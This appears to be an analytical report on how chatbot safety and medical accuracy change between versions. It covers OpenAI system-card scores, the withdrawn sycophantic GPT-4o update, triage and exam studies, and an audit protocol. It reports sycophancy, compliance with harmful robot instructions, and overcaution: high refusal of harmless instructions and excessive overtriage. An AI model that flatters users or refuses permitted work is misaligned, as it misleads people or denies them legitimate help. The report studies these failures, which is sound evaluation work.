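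OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was weak evidence of safety, since people often like a model that agrees with them. It also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the company had just trained the model to earn. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the model had become safer.

OpenAI withdrew the model quickly. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

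Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It said it would give expert testers' impressions more weight, add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

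Outsiders can check only part of this. OpenAI's later system cards include tests of emotional reliance and of replies to people with delusions, which overlap with sycophancy. But the cards for May and August 2026 give no separate sycophancy score, so readers cannot tell how close either version came to the behaviour that caused the withdrawal.

### The October 2025 update

In October 2025 OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had cut inadequate responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, the work covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. More than 170 mental-health experts helped OpenAI with it.

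The company's advertised range of 65% to 80% is an estimate for live traffic and is easy to confuse with its results from prepared tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that in those tests, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence. Unacceptable replies therefore fell by 89%, 61% and 94% respectively, all outside the advertised range.

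OpenAI's system card uses automated graders to compare the August and October versions, and it gives two self-harm scores. The score for replies to people who expressed an intention to harm themselves rose from 0.874 to 0.933, and the score for replies to requests for self-harm instructions rose from 0.805 to 0.890. In both cases the share of unacceptable replies fell by a little under half, which is a real improvement but well short of 65%.

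Outside experts also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and judged that the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. Of these results, only this one rests on human judgement, but it compares the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o rather than with the version the update replaced.

#### A critical comparison with GPT-4o

Two weeks before OpenAI published these figures, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 was more harmful than GPT-4o. Its researchers sent both models the same 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and drug use. They judged 63 of GPT-5's replies harmful (53%), compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (43%).

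OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect the October update and that the researchers had used the programming interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards. Both points limit what the study shows about ChatGPT after 3 October, but they do not rebut its finding about the earlier model. OpenAI's own scores for the August version also suggest that this version had serious weaknesses.

The difference of 11 prompts could be due to chance, depending on how many results changed between the models. If 18 prompts got worse and 7 got better, the McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.04. If 19 got worse and 8 got better, the p-value is just above the usual limit of 0.05. The Center could settle this by publishing each prompt's result for both models, and anyone could test later versions with the same prompts.

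| Result | Versions compared | Who or what judged the replies |
|---|---|---|
| 65–80% fewer inadequate replies | GPT-5 before and after the October update, in live traffic | OpenAI |
| Acceptable replies about psychosis up from 27% to 92% | GPT-5 of August and of October | Automated graders |
| 39–52% fewer problematic answers | GPT-4o and GPT-5 of October | Outside experts |
| Harmful replies up from 52 to 63 out of 120 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 before the October update | Center for Countering Digital Hate |

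All four results could be right. GPT-5 may have been worse than GPT-4o on these subjects when it came out in August and better after October. If so, the default model was less safe for people in distress for about eight weeks, and part of the improvement announced in October reversed that decline.

### Declines that add up

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, published in May 2026, gives mental-health scores for four versions. Each score is the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policies. The standard test checks the last reply in a prepared conversation. Another test checks every reply in simulated conversations, where a program plays a user who pushes the chatbot towards a bad answer.

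| Version | Self-harm, standard | Self-harm, simulated conversations | Emotional reliance, simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.836 | 0.842 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.936 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.884 | 0.924 | 0.995 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.878 | 0.913 | 0.963 |

OpenAI tested only the changes from GPT-5.3 Instant for statistical significance. On the standard self-harm test, the score changed by 0.6 points, and OpenAI described the two versions as comparable. But compared with GPT-5.2 Instant, the share of unacceptable replies had almost doubled, from 6.4% to 12.2%. In simulated conversations, it had more than tripled, from 2.4% to 8.7%.

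OpenAI does not give the number of cases, but readers can sometimes work out a minimum from the scores. In its August card, two versions score 0.846 and 0.844 on the standard self-harm test. These scores differ by at least one case and, allowing for rounding, by less than 0.003, so the test has at least 334 cases if OpenAI ran each case once. If the May test was as large, the fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 Instant was statistically significant. The p-value would be about 0.02 even under the least favorable assumption, that GPT-5.5 Instant passed every case GPT-5.2 failed.

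Most of that fall came in a single step, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant. But a score can also fall through a series of declines that are each too small to detect. Suppose a developer tests each release on the same 300 cases, and each release adds ten new failures and fixes four. The score falls by two points each time. Because p is about 0.18, the developer reports no significant change. After three releases, the score has fallen by six points. If no case changed more than once, comparing the first version directly with the last gives 30 new failures and 12 fixes, and p is about 0.008.

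A fixed older baseline would reveal this, but the result depends on which version is used. GPT-5.5 Instant did better than GPT-5.1 Instant on both self-harm tests. Using the highest earlier score as the baseline is also a little unfair to the new version, because the best of several uncertain scores is probably high partly by luck. Naming the baseline before testing avoids the problem.

Unacceptable replies in the emotional-reliance test rose about sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.7%, yet OpenAI found that the increase was not statistically significant. This could happen if there were few simulated conversations, since replies within one conversation are not independent. In that case, the test could not have ruled out a large increase, and "comparable" was too reassuring a description.

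### When the test changes as well

A fixed baseline helps only if the developer keeps rerunning it. OpenAI rescored the recent models for its August 2026 card but left GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Instant out of the table.

| Version | Self-harm, standard | Self-harm, simulated conversations | Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | Emotional reliance, users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.846 | 0.816 | 0.987 | – |
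| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.965 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.875 | 0.852 | 0.988 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.989 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.934 | 0.901 | 0.961 | 0.921 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.932 | 0.911 | 0.965 | 0.927 |

In OpenAI's May card, GPT-5.5 Instant scored slightly lower than GPT-5.3 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm, at 0.913 against 0.924. When OpenAI repeated the measurement in August, GPT-5.5 Instant scored slightly higher, at 0.839 against 0.816. Both models' scores fell between May and August by far more than the gap between them, which suggests that the test had become harder or the grading stricter. It would therefore be wrong to compare the May score for GPT-5.2 Instant with the August score for GPT-5.6 Sol and call the difference a decline.

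The August table also shows safety scores rising with updates and falling when the model is replaced, a pattern OpenAI does not discuss. GPT-5.5 Instant started with a lower emotional-reliance score than its predecessor, and the May update restored it. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced that model, the score fell back to about where GPT-5.5 Instant had started. The self-harm score in simulated conversations rose to 0.967 with the June update and then fell to 0.901. Perhaps some of the safety gained through updates does not carry over to the next model, and developers have to train it in again. Two changes of model are too few to be sure, but a hospital should be especially careful when the underlying model changes.

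#### Why OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol

In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unacceptable replies rose from 3.3% with the June update to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, an increase that OpenAI reported was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model after a trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results differed.

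Real conversations are better evidence than simulated ones if there are enough of them. OpenAI did not publish how many conversations about self-harm the trial included or how large an increase in failures it could have detected. Suppose each version took part in 1,000 such conversations and the old one failed in 5. If the new version failed in 10, the failure rate would have doubled, but two equally safe versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. The new version would have to fail in about 15 conversations for the difference to be statistically significant.

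Delaying GPT-5.6 Sol would also have left many people with less accurate answers to protect a much smaller number from more serious harm. The model made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on OpenAI's difficult prompts, including a set of medical, legal and financial questions.

OpenAI could have avoided some of that trade-off by giving everyone GPT-5.6 Sol in August but routing conversations about self-harm to the June update, as it had routed sensitive conversations in 2025. It would have had to run two models and reliably recognise the relevant conversations, and a person might have noticed a change of tone at a bad moment. But the model with the higher self-harm score would have kept handling those conversations while OpenAI investigated.

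### Three explanations for a decline

The next models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, came out in October 2026 with statistically significant declines in safety scores for self-harm and, for users under 18, emotional reliance. OpenAI said that a test was oversensitive, that a separate filter protects users, and that the test cases are deliberately hard. Each of these explanations could be true, but they need different checks.

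An oversensitive test marks acceptable replies as unacceptable. This can explain a decline only if the new version triggers more false alarms than the old one, perhaps because it discusses feelings more openly, since the same test judged both versions. Clinicians could check by reading the failed replies from both versions without knowing which version wrote each. If the failure rate rose from 3% to 9%, false alarms would explain the rise only if nearly all the additional failures were acceptable replies. An outsider without access to OpenAI's cases could write new ones, run both versions while the old one is still available, and have clinicians grade the replies. If OpenAI corrects the test, it should rescore the old version too.

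The fair way to check whether a filter makes up for a decline in safety is to compare the finished products, with the filter switched on for both models. Suppose the old model fails in 3% of cases, the new one fails in 9%, and a filter stops two-thirds of failures. If the old model already had this filter, its users saw failures in 1% of cases, while users of the new model with the filter would see them in 3%. Comparing the filtered new model with the unfiltered old one would hide this increase, because both fail in 3% of cases.

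Filters also suit some problems better than others. Simply blocking graphic sexual text, as OpenAI did in August, does little harm. Blocking a bad reply about suicide may leave someone in a crisis with no reply, so the filter has to replace it with something useful. Emotional reliance is even harder to filter, because it can develop over weeks of messages that each look harmless.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) shows why outsiders need to test such safeguards. The institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced its teen mode on 18 August. Parents who link their account to a teenager's are supposed to receive an alert in some high-risk situations. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts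 but received no alerts. They received alerts only for accounts that already contained weeks of sensitive conversations.

After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should. This is compatible with the self-harm score of 0.987 that OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol for users under 18, because a reply can obey OpenAI's policies and still leave out a referral that the institute considers necessary. The change over time is harder to interpret. The institute ran its first round in July and early August, and OpenAI switched to the GPT-5.6 models on 6 August, so the comparison may reflect both teen mode and the new model.

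The difficulty of the test cases can explain why a score is low, but not why it fell, since both versions faced the same cases. A test built around earlier models' failures should normally favour a new version. The choice of cases could partly explain the fall if OpenAI had trained the previous version to fix those particular conversations, because that version would then look safer on the test than in ordinary use. Running both versions on a random sample of real conversations would show whether the decline extends beyond the hard cases. Only OpenAI can do that directly, but an outsider can write ordinary, less provocative cases and check whether the new version still scores lower.

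OpenAI has also added a test called MentalHealthBench. The May and August cards don't include it, but the October card and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about GPT-6.1 Terra, each have a section on it. To compare scores over time, OpenAI would have to run older versions on the new test, as it did in October 2025 when it ran the August model on tests written after that model's release. Buyers of GPT-6 Luna should also check which version a score describes, because OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a further addendum for an update of 29 October, three weeks after the original card.

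### Who decides

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o release says only that "we" decided to launch. The company has more formal arrangements for severe risks. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists bodies including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which advises the company's leadership, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas must have corresponding safeguards. The cards for May and August report self-harm scores separately and state no minimum score for release. Their passages on self-harm also don't name the person or group that accepted the declines. After an incident, an auditor would want to know who saw the results, who objected and why they were overruled.

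A fixed minimum score would be simple to enforce. The Youth AI Safety Institute uses a threshold of 95% for five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell below it on three. Almost every version in the two tables above would have failed the same threshold on OpenAI's self-harm tests. But those tests consist of unusually difficult cases, so scoring 95% on them is much harder than on ordinary ones. A developer could also meet the threshold by making its test easier. Limiting how far scores can fall from a fixed baseline avoids both problems, provided that the developer uses the same test for every version.

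### Setting the rule beforehand

Teams under pressure to launch can usually find a reason to accept a bad result, so they should agree on the consequences before seeing the scores. A hospital or developer could start from a rule like this:

| Result | Decision | What would allow release |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm or crisis replies are significantly worse than the previous version's or the fixed baseline's | Hold back | Clinicians find the new failures acceptable, or the finished product does as well as the old one with the same safeguards on |
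| The test cannot rule out a decline larger than the agreed margin | Hold back | More cases, or a live trial large enough to detect such a decline |
| Expert testers object although the scores are good | Hold back | A new test of the problem they describe, run on both versions |
| A less serious measure falls, such as the score for tone | Release and disclose the decline | – |

Under the third row, OpenAI would have delayed the GPT-4o update while it wrote a test for sycophancy. Under the first row, it would have delayed GPT-5.6 Sol or sent conversations about self-harm to the June update. The rule would also have delayed some versions that later proved harmless. The developer can limit such delays by applying the rule only to high-risk subjects and releasing the rest of the product.

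The rule should name one person to sign the decision and require a record of any objections. It should also state what would trigger withdrawal, such as a set number of confirmed dangerous replies in the first week. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update within about a day of deciding to because it still had the earlier version ready to run. Before switching, a hospital that buys its model from a supplier should find out how long the old version will remain available.

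## What independent comparisons across versions have found

In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, on the same 45 vignettes. Newer models were no better overall at telling people whether to seek care.

The vignettes came from real people who had described their symptoms in an online community and asked what to do. Two physicians judged the right advice to be emergency care for 2 cases, an ordinary doctor's visit for 30 and waiting at home for 13. The team, at the Technical University of Berlin, ran each vignette ten times on each model, which produced 9,900 answers. The count of 22 models includes some twice because the team tested them at two reasoning settings.

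### Accuracy and caution

The most accurate model, o1-mini, gave the right advice 74% of the time, and the least accurate, GPT-4.1 nano, 44%. A program that always answered "see a doctor" would have scored 67%, because 30 of the 45 cases called for that. The top model did well largely by recommending a doctor. Its advice was right in 97% of answers about people who needed one and 15% of answers about people who could wait at home.

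Overtriage fell and then rose again. Kopka and colleagues report that it made up 100% of errors for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 69% for o4-mini at its high reasoning setting and 99% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Those percentages are easy to mistake for shares of patients, so the table shows overtriage as a share of each model's 450 answers.

| Model | Right | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 203 (45%) | 247 (55%) | 0 |
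| o4-mini, high setting | 310 (69%) | 96 (21%) | 44 (10%) |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 233 (52%) | 216 (48%) | 1 (0.2%) |

GPT-5.2's score of 52% is far below the roughly 70% that Kopka and colleagues describe as typical, and below the score for always answering "see a doctor". Their other figures imply that GPT-5.2 told about 29% of the people who needed an ordinary appointment to go to the emergency department, compared with about 10% for o4-mini. But o4-mini told people who needed a doctor to stay at home in 44 answers, compared with only one for GPT-5.2.

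GPT-5 was the only model to get an emergency wrong, failing in 2 of 20 attempts without reasoning and 3 of 20 with it. All five errors came from one of the two emergency cases. The study's other 20 entries handled that case correctly in all 200 attempts, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The failure was new in GPT-5 and did not appear in GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. A tester who ran the case once at each of GPT-5's settings would more likely than not have missed it.

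### Limits of the Berlin study

The study included only two emergencies, so it provides very little evidence about how models handle them. By the exact formula used earlier for tests without failures, a model that handled both correctly could still mishandle up to 78% of emergency types. The overall scores are also less certain than they appear. Kopka and colleagues put o1-mini's score between 69% and 78%, but that margin of error treats its 450 answers as separate cases. There were only 45 cases, which widens the range to roughly 61% to 86%. Differences between models are more certain than this suggests, because all of them were tested on the same cases. The team published the data behind its figures, so anyone could count the cases fixed and the new failures at each release.

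The fixed prompt may explain some of the overtriage. It offered three choices: emergency care now, a doctor in the next week or so, or waiting at home. None of these covered same-day care outside an emergency department, so models may have chosen emergency care when a same-day visit would have been enough. The models also could not ask follow-up questions.

The team also used a programming interface instead of the ChatGPT app. For *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 50 patients' questions to two models through both in April 2026. With GPT-5.3 Instant, 54% of the answers from the interface asked the patient for more information, compared with 76% in ChatGPT. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, the figures were 77% and 52%. An auditor using only the interface would have concluded that GPT-5.4 asked for more information more often than GPT-5.3, but in ChatGPT it did so less often.

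The medical content differed much less between the two routes, and the answers mentioned similar levels of care. The Berlin triage results may therefore apply to the app better than results about tone or follow-up questions would. However, Pu and colleagues tested single questions without memory or connected medical records, and either could make the two routes differ more in ordinary use.

### Exam questions

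Scores on medical exams rose steeply until about 2024. Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues (2026), in *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions*, combined 41 studies that tested models on subjects like anatomy and pharmacology. Two other teams gave the same exam to older and newer model versions.

| Comparison | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
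| Cheverko and colleagues, 41 studies | GPT-3 and 3.5: 59%; GPT-4: 82% | GPT-4o to o1: 90% |
| UK licensing questions, with answer options | GPT-4, June 2023: 88.0% | GPT-4, December 2024: 93.7% |
| UK licensing questions, without options | GPT-4, June 2023: 68.1% | GPT-4, December 2024: 81.7% |
| Chinese licensing exam, ChatGPT | GPT-4o: 87.2% | GPT-5.2: 89.3% |
| Chinese licensing exam, DeepSeek | R1: 92.0% | V3.2: 91.0% |

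In the studies that Cheverko and colleagues combined, the share of correct answers rose by about half, from 59% for the oldest group of models to 90% for the newest. They describe the newest group as more than six times as likely to answer correctly, but that figure compares odds rather than probabilities. The gain is too large to dismiss, although the studies used different questions and Cheverko and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies. The newest OpenAI model in the analysis is o1, so the results do not cover GPT-5 or later models.

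#### The UK exam and an impossible p-value

In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) typed 191 practice questions into ChatGPT in June 2023 and again 18 months later. They selected "GPT-4" from the menu both times, but OpenAI could have changed the model under that name.

The larger improvement came on questions without answer options, where the number of correct answers rose from 130 to 156. Baskaran and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00 for this rise and call it non-significant. But the McNemar test gives 1.00 only when the number of answers that changed from wrong to right is equal or nearly equal to the number that changed from right to wrong, and here the first number was larger by 26. GPT-4 got 35 answers wrong in the second round, so at most 35 changed from right to wrong and 61 from wrong to right. Even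 that split gives a p-value of about 0.01, and fewer changes from right to wrong would give a lower one. The improvement was statistically significant, and the printed p-value must be a mistake.

The p-value of 0.027 for questions with answer options looks right. Correct answers rose by 11, and in the exact McNemar test that rise gives this p-value only if the newer version fixed 16 questions and failed 5 that the older version had answered correctly. The paper does not report this split.

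GPT-4 could search the web in both rounds, and the questions and worked answers were freely available online. Part of the gain may therefore come from better searching. The team asked each question only once, so some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance.

#### The Chinese exam

*Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026) found that newer versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek did not score significantly higher than older ones on 600 questions from China's 2024 medical licensing exam. The older versions already scored around 90%, which left little room to improve. The questions might have been in GPT-5.2's training data, since its knowledge runs to August 2025, but its score rose by only two points.

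Wang and colleagues had two senior clinicians judge which wrong answers could harm a patient. ChatGPT's high-risk errors fell from 50 to 42, while DeepSeek's rose from 31 to 32. Roughly 60% to 65% of each version's errors were high-risk, so the upgrades did not make the remaining errors noticeably milder.

The statistical test did not pair each question's old and new results. ChatGPT gained 13 correct answers, which would be significant under the McNemar test, which does pair results, if GPT-5.2 failed 12 or fewer questions that the earlier version had answered correctly. The paper does not report how many it failed this way, so "no significant improvement" is a weaker finding for ChatGPT than it sounds.

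### Refusals and disclaimers

Some safety behaviour has improved steadily across one developer's models and unevenly across another's. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) asked 72 models to control a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as "The emergency alarm panel is sounding. Ignore it." An automated grader checked whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

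The average violation rate was 13.5% for Claude models, 28.0% for Gemini, 36.9% for GPT and 80.7% for Meta's Llama. GPT's average includes the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 93.3%. Later Claude and GPT models had lower violation rates than earlier ones, but Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen improved less consistently. Extra training on medicine did not reliably help, since only seven of 14 medical models had lower violation rates than the general models they came from.

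Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote every instruction to make it harmless and counted how often the models still refused. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, both high rates for Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%, though later Gemini models refused far fewer. Among the seven Claude models, and separately among the seven Gemini models, those that broke fewer rules tended to refuse more harmless requests. If an announcement reported only the results for harmful instructions, a version that also refused more harmless requests would appear to have improved with no drawback.

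The study's grader, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models under test, and the researchers checked only 45 responses by hand. Refusing to ignore an alarm is a different skill from recognising that a caller's headache could be a brain haemorrhage, so the study is better evidence about obedience to harmful orders than about medical advice.

Disclaimers, by contrast, have become less common. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models from 2022 to 2025 the same 500 medical questions. The share of answers in which the model said it was not a medical professional fell from 26.3% to 0.97%, though the first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rates also differed between developers. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. A year later, Gemini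 2.0 Flash gave one in 2.1%.

In a related test with medical images, models that diagnosed more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues consider this dangerous because people may mistake a confident answer for a doctor's opinion. The concern is reasonable, but they did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. An answer that began "Call an ambulance now" would therefore count as having no disclaimer, while one that said "I am an AI" and then recommended rest would count as having one. For this reason, the drop in disclaimers does not show that the advice became more dangerous.

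Comparisons of model families should also be checked for technical faults. In *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, Zolfaghari (2026) tested three open models on 300 questions from anxious parents or written in their style. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, had the lowest average safety score, 9.70 out of 15. But 24 of its requests had failed for technical reasons, and each was scored as zero. Without them, its average is about 10.5, slightly above the smaller models' 10.4. The study also reports progress since earlier models, but it takes the earlier models' scores from a previous evaluation instead of testing old and new models together.

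### Two versions of a sepsis model

Hospitals have compared two versions of Epic's sepsis model, a widely used medical prediction program, on the same patients. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018 and a new version in 2022. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 so that staff can start treatment early. Its buyers had to decide whether the new version was better, as buyers of a medical chatbot do when its supplier updates it.

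The original version of Epic's sepsis model did badly in outside tests. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) found an area under the curve of 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. This measure is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results across several outside studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

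Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new version sent alerts to staff while the old one kept calculating scores in the background. For the second row of the table, the researchers set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

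| Result across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 did better at every site. Its results fit Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the supplier's claim held up. Even so, at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

The comparison favours the new version in two ways. Each hospital had tuned version 2 on its own past patients before using it, so the results don't show how well it works without tuning. Version 2 also can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count, and did so for both versions for consistency. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Version 1 had no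 such restriction, so the comparison could not count any of these patients that version 1 would have caught and version 2 might have missed.

The measured performance of version 2 still depended on how sepsis was defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff the scores. The area under the curve was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 with three different standard definitions. A supplier could therefore report an improvement of 0.09 between releases by changing only the definition.

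### Why the results disagree

Exams mainly test knowledge, while advice on seeking care also requires a judgement about risk. GPT-5.2 with reasoning answered 89% of the Chinese exam questions correctly, but only 52% of its Berlin answers were correct. The model probably tended to avoid advising people to stay at home, since its high exam score makes it seem unlikely that it lacked the knowledge that minor ailments get better by themselves. A different system prompt might change this tendency, but more medical knowledge would do little to change it.

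Easy cases can also hide differences between models. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models on 240 clinical cases. All seven did well on tidy cases, but their results diverged sharply when the researchers made the patients' accounts messier, as real ones are. Rare cases barely affect an average, so a model that missed every emergency in the Berlin study would lose only four points.

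Greater caution improves some scores and worsens others. In the Berlin study, o4-mini scored 17 points higher than GPT-5.2 on accuracy and gave fewer answers that were too urgent (96 compared with 216). But it gave 44 answers that were not urgent enough, while GPT-5.2 gave one. GPT-5.2 therefore does better overall if wrongly keeping a patient at home is more than about 2.8 times as bad as sending one for unnecessary care (120 ÷ 43, the differences between the models' counts of each error).

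A developer can move along this scale without making the model better at telling serious cases from minor ones. Kopka and colleagues did this by taking the least urgent of each model's ten answers, which raised accuracy by four points on average and o4-mini's score on the home cases from 48% to 77%. They warn that the same rule could miss emergencies, with fatal consequences. With GPT-5, it would have missed an emergency that the model usually recognised.

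### Findings that hold across the designs

Models' medical knowledge has clearly improved since 2022. Dozens of exam studies found gains, and chance or leaked questions are unlikely to explain all of such a large improvement. The later plateau on the Chinese exam is consistent with this, because both product families were already scoring near the top.

The order of release is a poor guide to safety. Accuracy in the Berlin study rose and then fell, DeepSeek's exam score stayed level, and Gemini improved unevenly at refusing harmful orders. In the first edition of NOHARM, too, newer models were not reliably safer. The Claude and GPT models did get steadily better at refusing harmful orders, but they could have become worse at something else over the same period.

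Independent comparisons can also show real improvement. The sepsis comparison succeeded because the hospitals kept the old version running, used one definition of the outcome and knew which patients became ill. The Berlin study comes closest to this design among the chatbot studies, but it used physicians' opinions of the right advice instead of patients' outcomes.

None of these studies gives the same medical test to successive versions from mid-2026 or later, partly because publication takes months. The newest model is GPT-5.2 in the Berlin study and GPT-5.4 in Nakao and Takemoto's. The blinded study of breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, covers ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, but only one version from each developer. In high-risk cases, 88%, 78% and 68% of their responses, respectively,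 recognised every warning sign. Those figures could serve as a baseline for testing the models that have replaced these three on the same questions.

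## Running an outside audit that can be repeated at each release

By the time an outside study of a medical chatbot appears, a newer version has usually replaced the one it tested. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured this delay in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. They found 11,628 papers on language models in healthcare from January 2023 to June 2026, of which 5,775 named a model they could date. The average time from the model's release to the paper's publication grew from about four months to eighteen (1.33 to 6.08 quarters). The true delay is probably longer, because they assumed that each team had used the latest release of the model it named.

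Randomised trials, the strongest kind of evidence, tested some of the oldest models. Of the 58 trials that named a model, 62% tested a family that its developer had stopped updating, and half did not specify the version. Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts, so some of those trials may give the version in the full text.

They blame the choice of model rather than the length of trials, because trials of models still receiving updates were no further behind than other studies. That comparison includes only 22 trials and leaves out any whose model stopped receiving updates while the trial was running. GPT-3.5 would count as a poor choice for a two-year trial that started in early 2023, although it was current at the time. Their proposal to design trials so that researchers can replace the model without starting again makes sense either way.

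*BMJ Open* published an audit of five chatbots in April 2026, fourteen months after the researchers tested them in February 2025. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts per subject rated the answers and found 49.6% problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. By the day the audit was published, the name of ChatGPT's default model had changed at least four times.

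The audit can help in designing a new one. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, so a test with only yes-or-no questions would have missed most of them. The old answers are also a baseline, and experts could rate them again alongside answers from current versions. But the audit cannot show how often today's chatbots give problematic answers. It was a poor guide to ordinary use even in 2025, because the team wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation and asked each one only once.

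Anyone using that baseline should first check Grok's count of highly problematic answers. The press release from BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, gives it as 29 out of 50, but that number probably includes answers rated "somewhat problematic". If all 29 were highly problematic, the other four chatbots would have only 20 such answers combined, yet the researchers found no significant difference in quality between the five.

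### The protocol

1. **Register the plan.** Before the first round, the auditor posts the types of case, the definition of an unsafe answer, the paired analysis and the non-inferiority margin in a public registry. Later rounds need only a note of what has changed.
2. **Keep most cases private.** Out of 1,000 cases, the auditor might publish 50 so that readers can judge their quality. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full set, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. This lets the auditor prove later that it didn't change the cases after seeing the results.
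3. **Record the version, date, settings and route of access.** Pu and colleagues give the dates of their tests, the exact model names, the reasoning setting and whether web search was on. They also noted that ChatGPT Health switched on for only 42 of their 50 questions. The other eight were all about someone else's health, such as a relative's. Without that record, they would have credited ChatGPT Health with ordinary ChatGPT's answers to those eight questions.
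4. **Run the old and new versions in the same week.** Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, held back each question until every system was ready, then sent it to all of them within seconds. Each question went into a fresh chat, and they repeated the whole test five times.
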